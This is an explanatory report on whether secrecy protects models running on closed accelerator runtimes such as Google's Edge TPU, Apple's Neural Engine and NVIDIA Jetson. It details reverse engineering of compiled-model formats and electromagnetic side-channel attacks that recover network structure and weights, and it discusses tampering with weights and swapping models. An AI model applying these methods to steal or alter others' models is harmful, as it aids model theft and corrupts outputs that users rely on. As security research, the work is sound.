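# Security of closed-source neural network runtimes: what reverse engineering can recover and whether secrecy protects models

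## What a closed neural network runtime is and what its secrecy might protect

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks quickly and on little power. Manufacturers also call it a neural processing unit (NPU) or, at Google, a tensor processing unit (TPU). A trained network must be translated before an accelerator can run it. The manufacturer supplies a compiler, which translates the network into a file for that particular chip, called a compiled model, and the libraries, driver and firmware that load and run the file. This software is a closed runtime if the manufacturer leaves some or all of its source code and specifications unpublished.

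The Apple Neural Engine is one of the most widespread examples. Apple has built it into iPhone processors since 2017 and Mac processors since 2020. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a book-length study based on reverse engineering (working out how a product functions from the product itself), notes that Apple publishes no instruction set, no driver interface, and no way for a program to confirm that the engine ran a computation. An instruction set lists the binary commands a processor obeys and explains each field in them. Companies ship models they regard as valuable property through runtimes like this one, which raises the question of whether the missing documentation protects those models.

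### From trained file to chip

Google's Coral boards and modules, which carry a chip called the Edge TPU, are a small example of the whole path. Google's *Build Coral for your platform* includes a test program that identifies the bird in a photograph. The program uses a MobileNet, a compact image-recognition network whose design Google has published.

A network for the Edge TPU starts as a file from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning software. The file contains the network's operators, which are mathematical steps such as convolution or addition, along with their settings and connections. It also contains the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The developer converts the file to TensorFlow Lite, a compact format for small devices, and reduces each 32-bit number to 8 bits, as the Edge TPU requires. Nothing is secret at this stage, and the format is public and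 easy to recognize. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android service that runs models on the phone, identified the service's model from the four characters TFL3 near the start of a file.

Google distributes its Edge TPU compiler as a free, precompiled Linux program and documents much of its behaviour, but does not publish the source code. *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* lists forty operators that the chip supports and the restrictions on each. The compiler works through the network from the input, groups everything before the first unsupported operator into one block for the chip, and leaves the rest to the CPU. According to Google's *Edge TPU Compiler* documentation, it also decides in advance which weights to keep in the chip's roughly 8 MB of memory and which the chip must fetch from outside.

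The compiled model is still stored as a TensorFlow Lite file. A standard viewer shows a single "custom operation" containing the block compiled for the accelerator, followed by any operators left for the CPU, which are unchanged. If the whole network fits on the accelerator, as Google recommends, the viewer shows only the custom operation with an input and an output. Google has not published what the instructions inside that operation mean.

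To run the file, a program calls the runtime library, which communicates with the chip through an operating system driver. Google publishes the source code of the library and of the driver for Edge TPUs that connect over PCIe. The library compares a 64-bit number in the model with the number for the weights already on the chip. If they differ, it clears the chip's memory and loads the new weights. In Google's sample run, the first pass, which includes this loading, takes 11.8 milliseconds, and later passes take about 3.

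A driver's source code can reveal little about the instructions an accelerator runs. The Linux kernel documentation's *accel/rocket Rockchip NPU driver* describes a driver that switches the accelerator on and off, assigns it memory and submits jobs, and leaves everything else to other software. Such a driver can deliver compiled instructions without interpreting them. NXP, a maker of chips for cars and industrial equipment, has also offered the Linux project an open driver for its Neutron accelerator. When another developer pointed out that the library above the driver was closed, NXP's engineer Ciocoi Radulescu (2026), in *New driver for NXP's Neutron NPU*, replied that it was "closed for now", with the source probably a few months away. According to the driver's patch description, NXP distributes the firmware, the software on the accelerator's own control processor, only as a binary.

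Apple's public documentation stops at a much higher level, with the Core ML programming framework. Developers can request the Neural Engine through Core ML but cannot require it. Core ML divides the network among the CPU, the graphics processor and the Neural Engine by undisclosed rules.

Manufacturers seem to guard the compiler and the instruction set most closely, and the reason they give is mainly to protect their own technology, not their customers' models. *Not-a-GPU accelerator drivers cross the line* (Corbet, 2021) reported a dispute over Linux support for an accelerator from Habana Labs, which had opened its driver and library but not its compiler. Oded Gabbay, a Habana developer, argued that many AI chip companies "can't/won't open their software IP and patents", and that such a company's real value lies in this software. Since Gabbay was defending Habana's own engineering, any protection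 for a customer's network would be a side effect.

The hardware does not require secrecy, either. Vizoso (2025), a developer of open accelerator drivers, notes that Arm's Ethos accelerators have documentation and an open driver stack. Google also took a more open approach with a later design, the Coral NPU. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the Edge TPU "proprietary" and the Coral NPU "fully open source". The motive was partly commercial. In *Coral NPU*, Rutledge (2025) complained that compiling models for many proprietary processors is difficult and costly for developers. By October 2026 Google had added pages on the Coral NPU's matrix instructions and compiler, the same parts that remain closed for the Edge TPU.

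### Ahead-of-time and interpreted compilation

How much an outsider can learn from a compiled model depends heavily on the kind of compiler used. *NEUROSCOPE* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which identifies operators from their inputs and outputs, describes the two main kinds.

An ahead-of-time compiler turns every operator in the network into its own piece of machine code. If a bird classifier contains one convolution that covers 3×3 patches of the image and another that covers single pixels, the program has two separate functions, each with its patch size built in. An analyst can examine this code without running it, which is called static analysis. A disassembler turns the machine code back into readable commands, and the analyst looks through them for the nested loops typical of a convolution. Earlier tools for recovering networks work from such code, but they depend closely on particular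 compilers. One of them, BTD, needs separate training for different versions and optimisation settings of the same compiler.

In the interpreted approach, the device has a general library with one function for each operation, such as convolution or addition, and a data file, often in the manufacturer's own format, that determines which functions run, in what order and with what settings. The library's code can be identical whether the device recognises birds or faces. Disassembling it reveals the convolution routine but not how often the network uses it. To recover the network's structure from the data file by static analysis, an analyst has to trace how the library turns each field into a function call, through several layers of code. Wu and colleagues report that earlier static tools do not support this. An alternative is dynamic analysis, which involves running the program and recording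 which functions it calls and on which data.

When the library uses an accelerator, it hands over a whole group of operators at once and gets back only the final result, so an analyst can't see the steps in between. On the CPU, the same library would call the operators one by one and leave each intermediate result in ordinary memory. Runtimes usually include CPU versions of every operator, because accelerators support only some of them and manufacturers want their software to keep working when the accelerator is absent. An analyst who can trigger this CPU fallback can see the intermediate results.

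The Edge TPU combines the two approaches. A general library interprets the outer TensorFlow Lite file, but the compiler has already turned the block inside it into instructions for the accelerator. An analyst would gain little by hiding the chip from the library to force the model onto the CPU, because the file no longer contains the original operators for the CPU to run.

### Undocumented, obfuscated and encrypted

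A compiled model is undocumented if the manufacturer has not released a description of its format. People often call such a model protected, even if nothing else hides its contents. The bytes still follow fixed rules, because the chip has to execute them, and the rules are the same for every customer. Once someone works out the rules and publishes them, every other model in that format becomes easier to read.

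An obfuscation tool deliberately rewrites a program to make it harder to analyse without changing the result it computes, for instance by replacing meaningful names or adding misleading code. The rewriting can differ between products, so work on one model may not carry over to another. The file still contains everything a device needs to run the model.

An attacker who knows exactly how a model's weights were encrypted still cannot read them without the key. This is an example of Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. But an ordinary accelerator cannot compute on encrypted weights, so the device has to decrypt them first, and they are vulnerable once it does.

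Core ML contains all three. Apple's programming tool, Xcode, compiles a developer's model into Apple's own format. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) found that anyone who extracts such a file from an app can inspect it with some effort. Xcode can also encrypt the file if the developer adds one setting, as Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes. Apple told developers in 2020 that the model then stays encrypted in transit and on disk, and that the system decrypts it only in memory.

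Pastuszak, a security consultant, identified the cipher protecting the model as AES-128, a public standard, and worked out how Apple arranges the encrypted file. This did not reveal the key, which Apple protects with a heavily obfuscated system called FairPlay. Although the file remained unreadable, Pastuszak was able to use the model by attaching a debugger to the running app and calling the model directly with chosen inputs.

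### Assets, attackers and degrees of recovery

Whether that outcome is a success for the defence depends on what the developer wanted to protect. The weights are an obvious candidate, since producing them takes training data and computing time. The model structure, meaning a network's operators, their settings and how they connect, can be valuable too. Wu and colleagues point out that designing one takes expertise and a lot of computation, and that knowing it helps with further attacks, such as stealing the weights or crafting inputs that fool the model.

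The bird classifier's structure is public, though, because it is a MobileNet. Google encourages developers to retrain existing networks of this kind, in some cases only the last layer. In Google's scheme for retraining on the device itself, the last layer runs on the CPU, outside the compiled block, and its weights are accessible. If the rest of the network came from a public model, the compiled block hides only what is already public, while the layer the developer retrained is readable.

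Users could also lose the privacy of the photographs, speech or health data they put into a model, and they rely on the model working correctly. An attacker who can alter a model may plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves the rest normal. The host system, the phone or server around the accelerator, is also at risk. Accelerators read and write its memory under instructions that the operating system may be unable to interpret. farnz, a commenter on Corbet's article, argued that kernel developers who do not know what the instructions do cannot tell an intended memory access from a security bug.

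Research on defences has concentrated on model theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of models that run on users' devices, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers concern model theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern attacks that fool a model, but none of the defence papers is devoted to them.

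Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. Some can only submit inputs and see outputs, as with an online service. Others have a copy of the model file, perhaps from an app package or a firmware update. An attacker who controls the device's software can also run the model under a debugger, replace libraries and read memory. An attacker with physical access can use side channels, which leak information through physical effects of a computation such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also include attackers who run their own program on the same device, because timing can leak information to them too.

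These positions overlap in practice, and a customer who bought the device may occupy all of them. An unpublished format could hinder only attackers who already have the file or control the software, not those who can only send queries.

An analyst may recover only a model's structure, or its weights, exactly or nearly so. A working copy is a model that does the same job as the original, and Jagielski and colleagues (2019) divide the aim of making one into narrower goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Here, O(x) is the original's output on an input x, and Ô(x) is the copy's.

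- A functionally equivalent copy satisfies Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible x.
- A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original as often as possible on a chosen distribution of inputs, say photographs of birds. For simple labels, it maximises the probability that Ô(x) = O(x).
- A copy with high task accuracy maximises the probability that Ô(x) = y, where y is the true answer.

If the original mistakes one species of macaw for another, a high-fidelity copy should repeat the mistake. A copy built for accuracy need not.

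An attacker can train an imperfect copy of a model on the original's answers without knowing its weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the imitator had all the training data and settings but reached a fidelity of only 93.4%, because training involves randomness. The paper also cites evidence that knowing the model's structure raises fidelity, so even partial recovery from a compiled file has some value to a thief.

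A thief can also get a working copy of a model by copying the compiled file byte for byte, without understanding its format. Google's compiled bird classifier can be downloaded and run on an Edge TPU with a suitable version of the runtime library. A rival's compiled model for the same chip would run the same way if it were unencrypted and not tied to one device. The unpublished format becomes an obstacle when the thief wants to move the model to other hardware, retrain it or inspect it.

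Keeping the format secret could protect these assets by making recovery so laborious that most thieves give up. It could also fail against anyone with patience and a device to study, and mainly hinder outside researchers looking for flaws in the compilers, drivers and firmware that users depend on. How well secrecy works depends largely on whether an attacker has to repeat the work for every model or only do it once for the whole format.

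## Google Edge TPU: reading a compiled model by comparing files

Google has not published the Edge TPU's instruction set, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from two small open projects. George Hotz, the programmer behind the neural network library tinygrad, started the earlier one, edgetpuxray. In *Tinygrad on Coral TPU's*, metacritical asked whether tinygrad would ever run on the chip. Hotz called it a "weird custom undocumented arch" and thought it hardly worth the time, but he had worked out "a good bit of it". Ricardo de Azambuja later built on this work in libredgetpu, a Python driver that runs compiled models without Google's runtime. *Edge TPU Hardware Analysis & Custom Computation Findings* (De Azambuja, 2026) describes what the two projects decoded and where they had to guess.

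Both projects depend on Google's free compiler. An analyst can compile any number of tiny networks, changing one detail each time, and see which bytes of the output differ. The networks don't need training. Google tells developers who report a compiler failure that a model with random weights is enough.

### Inside the custom operation

The custom operation in a compiled file is named edgetpu-custom-op. It contains a package in a Google format called DarwiNN, which stores the chip's instructions separately from the network's weights. If the weights fit into the chip's memory, the package holds two programs, one that loads the weights and one that runs the network. If they don't fit, the package holds a single program, and the host computer must send weights again for every input.

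De Azambuja read the sizes of these parts from several compiled files. A layer that multiplies its input by a 256×256 matrix has a loading program of 67 instructions, a running program of 264 and about 66 KB of weight data. SSDLite MobileDet, a 134-operator network that finds objects in photographs, has a loading program of 843 instructions, a running program of 14,629 and 4.8 MB of weight data. An 8192×8192 matrix is too big for the chip, so its package has a single program of 723 instructions and 64 MB of weight data.

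Instructions and weights also travel separately. On the USB version of the chip, the host puts a short header on each block of data with its length and a type number (0 for instructions, 1 for inputs, 2 for weights and 3 for outputs). Anyone who can record the traffic can pick out the weights by their type number, and edgetpuxray includes a tool that intercepts this traffic on the host.

De Azambuja tested the split by running the loading program once and skipping it for later inputs. For a 2048×2048 matrix, the first run took 13.64 milliseconds and later runs took about 0.27, with identical outputs. The weights had stayed on the chip, so the second program could use them without reloading them.

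Besides the instructions and the weights, a driver needs the package's list of transfers, which gives them in the order the chip requires. The first version of libredgetpu didn't follow this list. It sent all the instructions and then the whole input, which worked for simple models. With PoseNet, which locates a person's joints in an image, the chip accepted the data but returned nothing. PoseNet's image, about 925 KB, has to arrive in two pieces that overlap by about 36 KB. Once the driver followed the list, PoseNet located all 17 body points.

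### Changing one thing at a time

The edgetpuxray collection has about two dozen compiled programs. Most apply one operation to each number in a short list, such as adding one, doubling, halving, quartering, or replacing negative numbers with zero (ReLU, a common step in neural networks). A few are larger, including a 256×256 matrix multiplication and part of Inception, an image-recognition network. One script extracts the instructions from a compiled file, and another compares two programs.

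Each instruction is 16 bytes long. De Azambuja found that the doubling and halving programs each have 179 instructions, or 2,864 bytes, and differ only in the 108th. Only one field of that instruction changes, from hexadecimal 406 in the doubling program to 006 in the halving program, which is a difference of one bit.

The programs for adding one and for ReLU also differ from the doubling program only at the 108th instruction. The other 178 instructions presumably handle tasks that all these programs share, such as fetching the input, waiting for transfers to finish and sending back the output. Much of the method's value lies in isolating the one that differs, because an analyst who had only the halving program would face 179 unknown instructions and couldn't tell that only one had much to do with the arithmetic.

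Another set of programs halves lists of different lengths. As the list grows, one field takes the values 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, so it almost certainly holds the length. Other fields that control transfers also change, and the program for the longest list has 216 instructions.

Comparing files can also mislead. The ordinary PC and 64-bit Arm versions of the same halving program differ in 18 instructions. Because the arithmetic is equivalent, De Azambuja attributes the differences to the compiler ordering instructions and setting up transfers differently. An analyst who changed the network and the target machine at the same time could easily have mistaken these differences for part of the operation.

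One model divides by two and another by four, but their programs are identical in every byte, and both files store the weight as 127.

### Where the arithmetic happens

The explanation is in how these models represent numbers. Each 8-bit value is a whole number from −128 to 127. Two further numbers, a zero point and a scale, tell software what it stands for:

real value = (stored value − zero point) × scale

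In the doubling model, the weight has a stored value of 127, a zero point of −128 and a scale of 0.00784314. The real weight is therefore (127 + 128) × 0.00784314 = 2.0. The halving and quartering models have the same stored value and zero point, but smaller scales.

| Program | Stored weight | Weight scale | Real weight | Input scale | Output scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 127 | 0.00784314 | 2.0 | 0.00783911 | 0.01567822 |
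| Halving | 127 | 0.00196078 | 0.5 | 0.00784227 | 0.00392114 |
| Quartering | 127 | 0.00098039 | 0.25 | 0.00784118 | 0.00196029 |

The stored weight is the same each time because the conversion software sets the scale to fit the values being stored. If a layer has only one weight, that weight is stored at the top of the range, whether it is 2.0 or 0.25.

After multiplying an input by a weight, the chip has to fit the result back into 8 bits on the output's scale. The formula above implies that the stored output should be:

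stored output = output zero point + M × (stored weight − weight zero point) × (stored input − input zero point)

Here M is the rescaling constant, equal to input scale × weight scale ÷ output scale. For the doubling model, M is 0.00783911 × 0.00784314 ÷ 0.01567822, or about 1/255. The bracketed term containing the weight is 255, so multiplying it by M gives about 1. Since the input and output zero points are both 0, the chip returns the number it received.

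Suppose the input is 0.5. Software on the host divides it by the input scale and sends the chip 64. The chip returns 64, and the software multiplies this by the output scale to get 1.003, the nearest value to 1 that the format allows. In the quartering model, the chip also receives and returns 64, but the software multiplies it by a smaller scale and gets 0.125. The models that add or subtract one work in much the same way, with a shifted output zero point.

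These scales and zero points are in the outer TensorFlow Lite file, which is the public part of the format. Someone with only the chip's program and its weight data could not tell halving from quartering.

Getting such conventions wrong can produce errors that are easily mistaken for different ones. One of de Azambuja's models, which tracks a bright spot in an image, appeared to give results with the wrong sign, so the driver negated them. In February 2026 de Azambuja found that the outputs were actually off by 128, because the chip always returns numbers from 0 to 255, even for a model whose outputs should run from −128 to 127. With that offset corrected, the chip's results for eight test images matched the CPU's byte for byte.

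The one-weight programs exaggerate how much of a model's meaning is outside the chip's program. In a layer with many weights, the stored values show the weights' relative sizes. For example, weights of 2.0 and 0.4 are stored as 127 and −77 under the doubling model's scale, and weights of 0.5 and 0.1 are stored as the same two values under the halving model's scale. Someone who reads the two bytes and knows the zero point learns that one weight is five times the other, but not how large either is.

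Real networks also have many layers inside the custom operation, but the outer file gives scales only for the operation's inputs and outputs. For DeepLabV3, a network that labels each pixel of an image, the file gives scales for one input and two outputs. The chip has to rescale the numbers between the inner layers, so the package must contain the constants for this somewhere.

De Azambuja suspects that M is stored in either the 108th instruction or the constant fc056600 (hexadecimal), which appears in all the simple programs. Comparing the programs can't confirm either location, because M is about 1/255 whether the program doubles, halves, quarters, adds one or subtracts one. A useful test would compare two models that differ only in M.

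The constants might be stored with the weights instead of in the instructions. A 256×256 matrix has 65,536 weights, which take up exactly 64 KB, but the compiler reserves 66 KB on the chip for them. The extra 2 KB is eight bytes for each of the layer's 256 outputs. It could be padding, but it could also hold a rescaling constant and an offset for each output.

### What Google's code and patents gave away

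The compiler is closed, but Google's open runtime, *Edge TPU runtime library (libedgetpu)*, has to read the files it produces. The runtime's code therefore includes a commented description of the package's layout, so analysts did not have to work it out.

Memory addresses provide one of the most useful clues. The compiler can't know where in memory the host will put the input, output and weights, so it leaves gaps in the instructions and adds a table showing where each gap is and which address belongs there. The simple programs have eight gaps, each starting at bit 70 of a 128-bit instruction. The runtime's code shows that these instructions copy a constant into a register, a small storage slot inside the processor. An analyst can use the table to learn where the instructions hold a 32-bit constant, what one kind of instruction does, and which parts of a program deal with inputs, weights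 and outputs. The table also preserves the names of the model's input and output, which are "x" and "Identity" in these programs.

Another file in the runtime, *apex csr offsets*, lists control registers that the host can use to operate the chip. According to a comment in the file, the names intentionally match those in the hardware. One register starts the processor, stops it or makes it run a single instruction. Others let the host read the processor's 32 working registers.

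An analyst can also test instructions by running them on the chip. In edgetpuxray, Hotz wrote a small assembler, a tool that turns readable commands into the chip's binary instructions. An analyst can use it to write a program that puts a known constant into a register and stops, then run the program and check whether the register holds the constant. The same method works for addition, comparison and other ordinary processor instructions. These tests give stronger evidence than a difference between two files, which only shows that a field matters.

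Google's patents were a third source. *Neural network instruction set architecture* (Narayanaswami, Woo and colleagues, 2017), a patent published in December 2017, describes an instruction set for neural networks. Google announced the Edge TPU boards in July 2018 (Rutledge, 2018, *New AIY Edge TPU Boards*). If the patent does describe this chip's design, as de Azambuja believes, the basic ideas were public more than seven months before the announcement.

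A later patent from the same family, *Neural network instruction set architecture* (2022), explains the main one. A convolution uses nested loops over the rows, columns and channels of an image. An ordinary processor needs many instructions to count through these loops and compute each number's memory address. In the patented design, a single instruction gives the layer type and the values that define its loops, and a dedicated circuit does the counting. An analyst reading a program for this design would not see the nested loops that identify a convolution in ordinary machine code, and would need to know which instruction fields hold the layer's dimensions.

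The patents are most convincing on the chip's memory, where two other independent kinds of evidence support them. *Neural Network Accelerator with Parameters Resident on Chip* (Temam, Khaitan and colleagues, 2019) describes a "narrow" memory for inputs and intermediate results and a "wide" one for weights, which the host loads before the first input. The Edge TPU has control registers for moving data between narrow and wide memory in both directions. De Azambuja's timings show that the weights stay on the chip between runs.

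The evidence on individual instructions is much less convincing. De Azambuja tried to match a 5-bit field in the chip's instructions to a table of 13 operations, numbered 0 to 12, in a related patent. The numbers 4 to 8 agree. But the match also pairs operations 10 and 11 with the field values 10 and 11 in hexadecimal, which are 16 and 17 in decimal. The value 4, one of the most common, is explained both as an instruction that brings in data and as one that makes the processor wait.

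Patents also tend to cover several versions of an idea. The 2022 patent describes one version that calculates a memory address by multiplication and another that uses only addition, and it doesn't show which one Google built. An analyst can learn from a patent what to look for, but still has to find it in the chip's programs.

### The fields that remain unknown

De Azambuja maps all 128 bits of the instruction, but some of the labels are placeholders. The best-understood part controls the ordinary processor inside the chip, which does simple arithmetic, makes comparisons and controls the rest of the hardware. Analysts also know how a program starts and stops, and which sequence of instructions sends results to the host.

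The instructions for the hardware that does a network's multiplications are only partly decoded. An 18-bit field at the top of the instruction has no confirmed meaning, and neither does a single bit near the bottom. A 5-bit command field takes 20 different values in the collected programs, and de Azambuja can only suggest what they select. Many of the codes for operations on whole lists of numbers have vague or tentative labels, such as "config" or "requantize?". De Azambuja concludes that anyone who wants to use this hardware still has to generate the program with Google's compiler and perhaps modify it afterwards.

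The 18-bit field may be the most important for recovering a model's structure. De Azambuja thinks it sets up the loops described in the patents, because some of its values look like the settings such loops would need. If so, the field helps determine the dimensions of each layer. Without decoding it, an outsider with someone else's compiled file can still read the shapes of the network's inputs and outputs, the amount of weight data, the number of instructions and the memory the network needs. These are enough to distinguish a large network from a small one, or perhaps to recognise a well-known model, but not to list the layers. TPUXtract recovered the layers by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions instead.

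It is unclear how much of the remaining secrecy is due to difficulty and how much to lack of interest. The developer of edgetpuxray considered the chip "pretty abandoned", with no real updates to Google's code since 2020. De Azambuja mostly suggests continuing with the same method by compiling more variants, changing individual fields and running the programs one instruction at a time. Nothing in the published work suggests that this method had stopped producing results. The instructions of a more popular chip with a free compiler might not have stayed private for so long, though Apple's Neural Engine, which has a far larger audience, still has no official description of its program format.

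### Reading and changing the weights

Gaps in the recovered instruction set protect a model's weights less than its structure. The weights are stored unencrypted in their own part of the package, and their number format is public. A thief would still need to know the order of a large layer's weights, because the chip divides the work among several units. The rescaling constants are also missing, but there are far fewer of them than weights. If the model is a retrained public network, the thief may also have most of the original weights for comparison.

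Copying the weights to another chip therefore looks like a limited problem, well suited to the comparison method. But neither project has published a complete set of weights recovered from an unfamiliar multi-layer model. The closest result is from de Azambuja, who extracted weights from the DeepLabV3 layers that the compiler had left for the CPU. Those layers are in the ordinary public format, so the result doesn't show whether weights can be recovered from the compiled block.

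De Azambuja argues that it should be possible to change a compiled model's weights without understanding its instructions. The host could send the compiled program new weight data of the same size, or rerun the loading program with different values. The new weights would have to suit the dimensions and rescaling constants that the compiler fixed in advance, and the host would have to resend the whole block to change any weight. De Azambuja proposes this for robots that need to switch quickly between behaviours. The argument is based on the design of the package and the USB protocol, and de Azambuja reports no experiment in which new weights produced the expected outputs.

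An attacker with access to the device could make the same kind of change, but planting a backdoor this way would take a good understanding of the weights. Replacing the whole model is much easier. The attacker can train a different network with the same inputs and outputs, compile it with Google's free compiler and swap the files.

The consequences of tampering depend on which part of the package the attacker changes. In the Android Open Source Project's *Compilation caching*, its guidance for makers of Android accelerator drivers, Google distinguishes stored constants from stored machine code. Altered constants should cause nothing worse than wrong outputs, while altered code could change how the driver behaves. This distinction is sensible for the phone's security, but wrong outputs may be enough for an attacker to harm someone who relies on the model's answers.

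Keeping the format secret does little to prevent any of this, because the attacker can use the instructions without decoding them. A digital signature would help more. Google's runtime code includes a setting, in the file *driver options*, for a public key that the runtime can use to verify compiled packages. The check protects the model only if the attacker can't replace the software that performs it. libredgetpu already runs models without Google's library, and the chip also accepts edgetpuxray's hand-written programs, which Google never signed.

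## Edge TPU and NVIDIA Jetson: recovering models from electromagnetic emissions

An attacker can identify a model's layers from the Edge TPU's electromagnetic emissions, without decoding any of the chip's instructions. Circuits emit a weak signal as they switch, and the signal varies with the computation. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recorded this signal while the chip ran a network, then compared it with recordings of layers they had built themselves. They recovered the structure of 18 networks almost without error.

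The researchers didn't know the chip's instruction set or internal design, but they could use Google's free compiler to compile any candidate layer for the chip.

### Finding the signal

The target was Google's Coral Dev Board. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink so that a probe could sit close to the chip, then ran a small network while a motorised table moved the probe over a 10 × 10 grid. They ignored frequencies up to 240 MHz, which other parts of the board use. Above that, the signal peaked at 500 MHz, which they took to be the chip's clock rate. They then fixed the probe at the grid point where the 500 MHz signal was strongest.

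The clock rate fits the chip's advertised speed. Kurian and colleagues assume, from an earlier study, that the chip has 64 × 64 multiplying units. If each does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the total is:

64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million = 4.096 trillion operations a second

Google's *Coral Dev Board datasheet* (2022) gives 4 trillion operations a second. Google had published the clock rate for other products with the same chip, although Kurian and colleagues describe it as undisclosed. Google's *Manage the PCIe module temperature* gives a maximum of 500 MHz for the plug-in card, and its *Accelerator Module datasheet* gives 4 trillion operations a second at the same maximum frequency.

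The researchers had the board raise the voltage on one of its pins to mark the start of each run. A pattern detector then aligned the start of each recording more precisely. The method needs only one recording of the unknown network and one of each candidate. A typical layer lasts 5 to 8 microseconds, or 6,000 to 10,000 samples at 1.25 billion samples a second.

### Matching one layer at a time

The recording begins with the conversion of the input to 8-bit numbers. The researchers treat the point where the signal first reaches 80% of its maximum as the start of the first layer, and discard everything before it. They then try every candidate on their list for that layer.

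| Layer type | Settings tried | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts, 6 filter sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (filters each channel separately) | 6 filter sizes, 2 activation functions, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Pooling (summarises each patch by its maximum or average) | 6 patch sizes, 2 kinds of summary, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
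| Fully connected (links every input to every output) | 1 to 1,000 outputs, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Addition and concatenation | one fixed pattern each | 2 |

That makes 5,530 candidates. The researchers compile each one, run it on the same board and record its emissions. Software slides the candidate's recording along the unknown network's, one sample at a time, and calculates the correlation at each position. The highest correlation identifies the layer's settings and where the layer starts in the unknown network's recording. For a version of MobileNet V1, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with eight 3×3 filters that move two pixels at a time.

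For the second layer, every candidate network starts with the recovered first layer, and only the second layer varies. The process repeats until fewer than about 5,000 samples remain.

This order matters because a layer's signal depends on the size of its input. The same pooling layer produces a very different recording after a convolution with 32 filters than after one with eight. Earlier attacks trained a classifier on recordings made in advance, which would have to cover every combination of layers. With about 5,000 possibilities per layer, two layers give 25 million combinations. Matching one layer at a time takes 5,530 recordings per layer, or 154,840 for the 28 layers of MobileNet V1.

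It is still slow, taking about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent recording the candidates. At that rate, MobileNet V1 takes 84 hours, and EfficientDet-Lite0, an object detector with 242 layers, takes 726 hours, or about a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest trying likely layers first, which could save much of that time because fully connected layers make up 90% of the candidates but are rare in image networks.

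### What the 99.91% covers

The 18 test networks are public models that Google offers for the Edge TPU. The researchers scored each attempt by how many corrections would turn the recovered list of settings into the true one. Average accuracy was 99.91%, and they recovered 14 of the networks without error. For MobileNet V2, which has 308 settings in 63 layers, the only mistake was recovering a fully connected layer's output count as 963 instead of 965.

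The score doesn't measure whether the attacker can work out all the connections between layers. Seventeen of the 18 networks have branches that later meet in an addition or a concatenation, which joins two sets of numbers end to end. One input comes from the layer just before, but the other could come from any earlier layer, and the recording looks the same whichever layer it is. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. After a wrong guess, the attacker can still recover later layers but ends up with the wrong network.

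To find an addition's other input layer, they set the weights of the known input layer to zero, along with those of one suspected layer at a time. The signal from the addition weakened most when the suspected layer was the right one. The test failed for concatenation, which only copies numbers and so produced the same signal whatever the numbers were.

The zeroing test also requires the attacker to alter the unknown model. Kurian and colleagues mention deliberately inducing hardware faults as one way to do this, but do not pursue it in practice. Overwriting weight data in the compiled file, as de Azambuja has proposed for other purposes, might be easier, but the attacker would first have to find out which bytes belong to which layer.

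The list of candidates is also shorter than a real attack would need. It includes only filter counts that are powers of two, from 8 to 2,048, whereas the standard MobileNet V2 has layers with 24, 96 and 144 filters. The researchers say an attacker can extend the list, which would be necessary for a network like MobileNet V2. Allowing every multiple of eight up to 2,048 would increase the number of convolution candidates from 432 to 12,288 and the time per layer from three hours to more than nine.

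The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can run thousands of chosen models on the same set-up as the unknown model. This is easy on a development board and doesn't need administrator access. A company that builds the chip into a locked camera could prevent it. The attacker would then have to record the candidate models' emissions on another board and hope that they resemble the camera's.

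TPUXtract gives a thief who already has the compiled file the structure needed to rebuild the network for other hardware. It does not recover the weights, so the thief would still have to train the rebuilt network or get the weights another way.

### Recovering weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovers a network's weights, assuming that the attacker already knows its structure, which is all that TPUXtract recovers. The attack targeted the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, small computers with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). It relies on electromagnetic emissions from the hardware, whereas Hermes, another attack, reads model data from the traffic between a computer and its NVIDIA card.

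A convolution multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The GPU cannot do this in one step, so it keeps a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

An attacker who knows the input and the old total can calculate the new total for every possible weight. Suppose the old total is 5 (0101 in binary) and the input is 2. A weight of 1 would make the new total 7 (0111), which changes one bit. A weight of 3 would make it 11 (1011), which changes three. Changing more bits tends to produce a stronger signal. One recording is far too noisy to identify the weight, but over millions of recordings with different inputs, the bit changes calculated from the correct weight match the rises and falls in the signal better than those calculated from the other weights.

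The attack is feasible because it recovers weights one at a time. The Jetson Nano's 16-bit format has 35,330 values between −5 and 5, the range that contains most trained weights. Finding the nine weights of a 3×3 filter one after another takes about 318,000 guesses, compared with about 10<sup>41</sup> for guessing all nine together.

The attacker must also know the order in which the GPU adds the products, which depends on TensorRT, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running networks. Horvath and colleagues worked out this order by disassembling the compiled GPU code with NVIDIA's cuobjdump tool. They then ran networks with weights they chose on identical hardware to learn when each weight affects the signal. On both boards, they placed the probe between capacitors near the chip, so they didn't need to scan the chip's surface in detail.

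They tested the attack on EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network, with randomly chosen weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | first two | first |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to make the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

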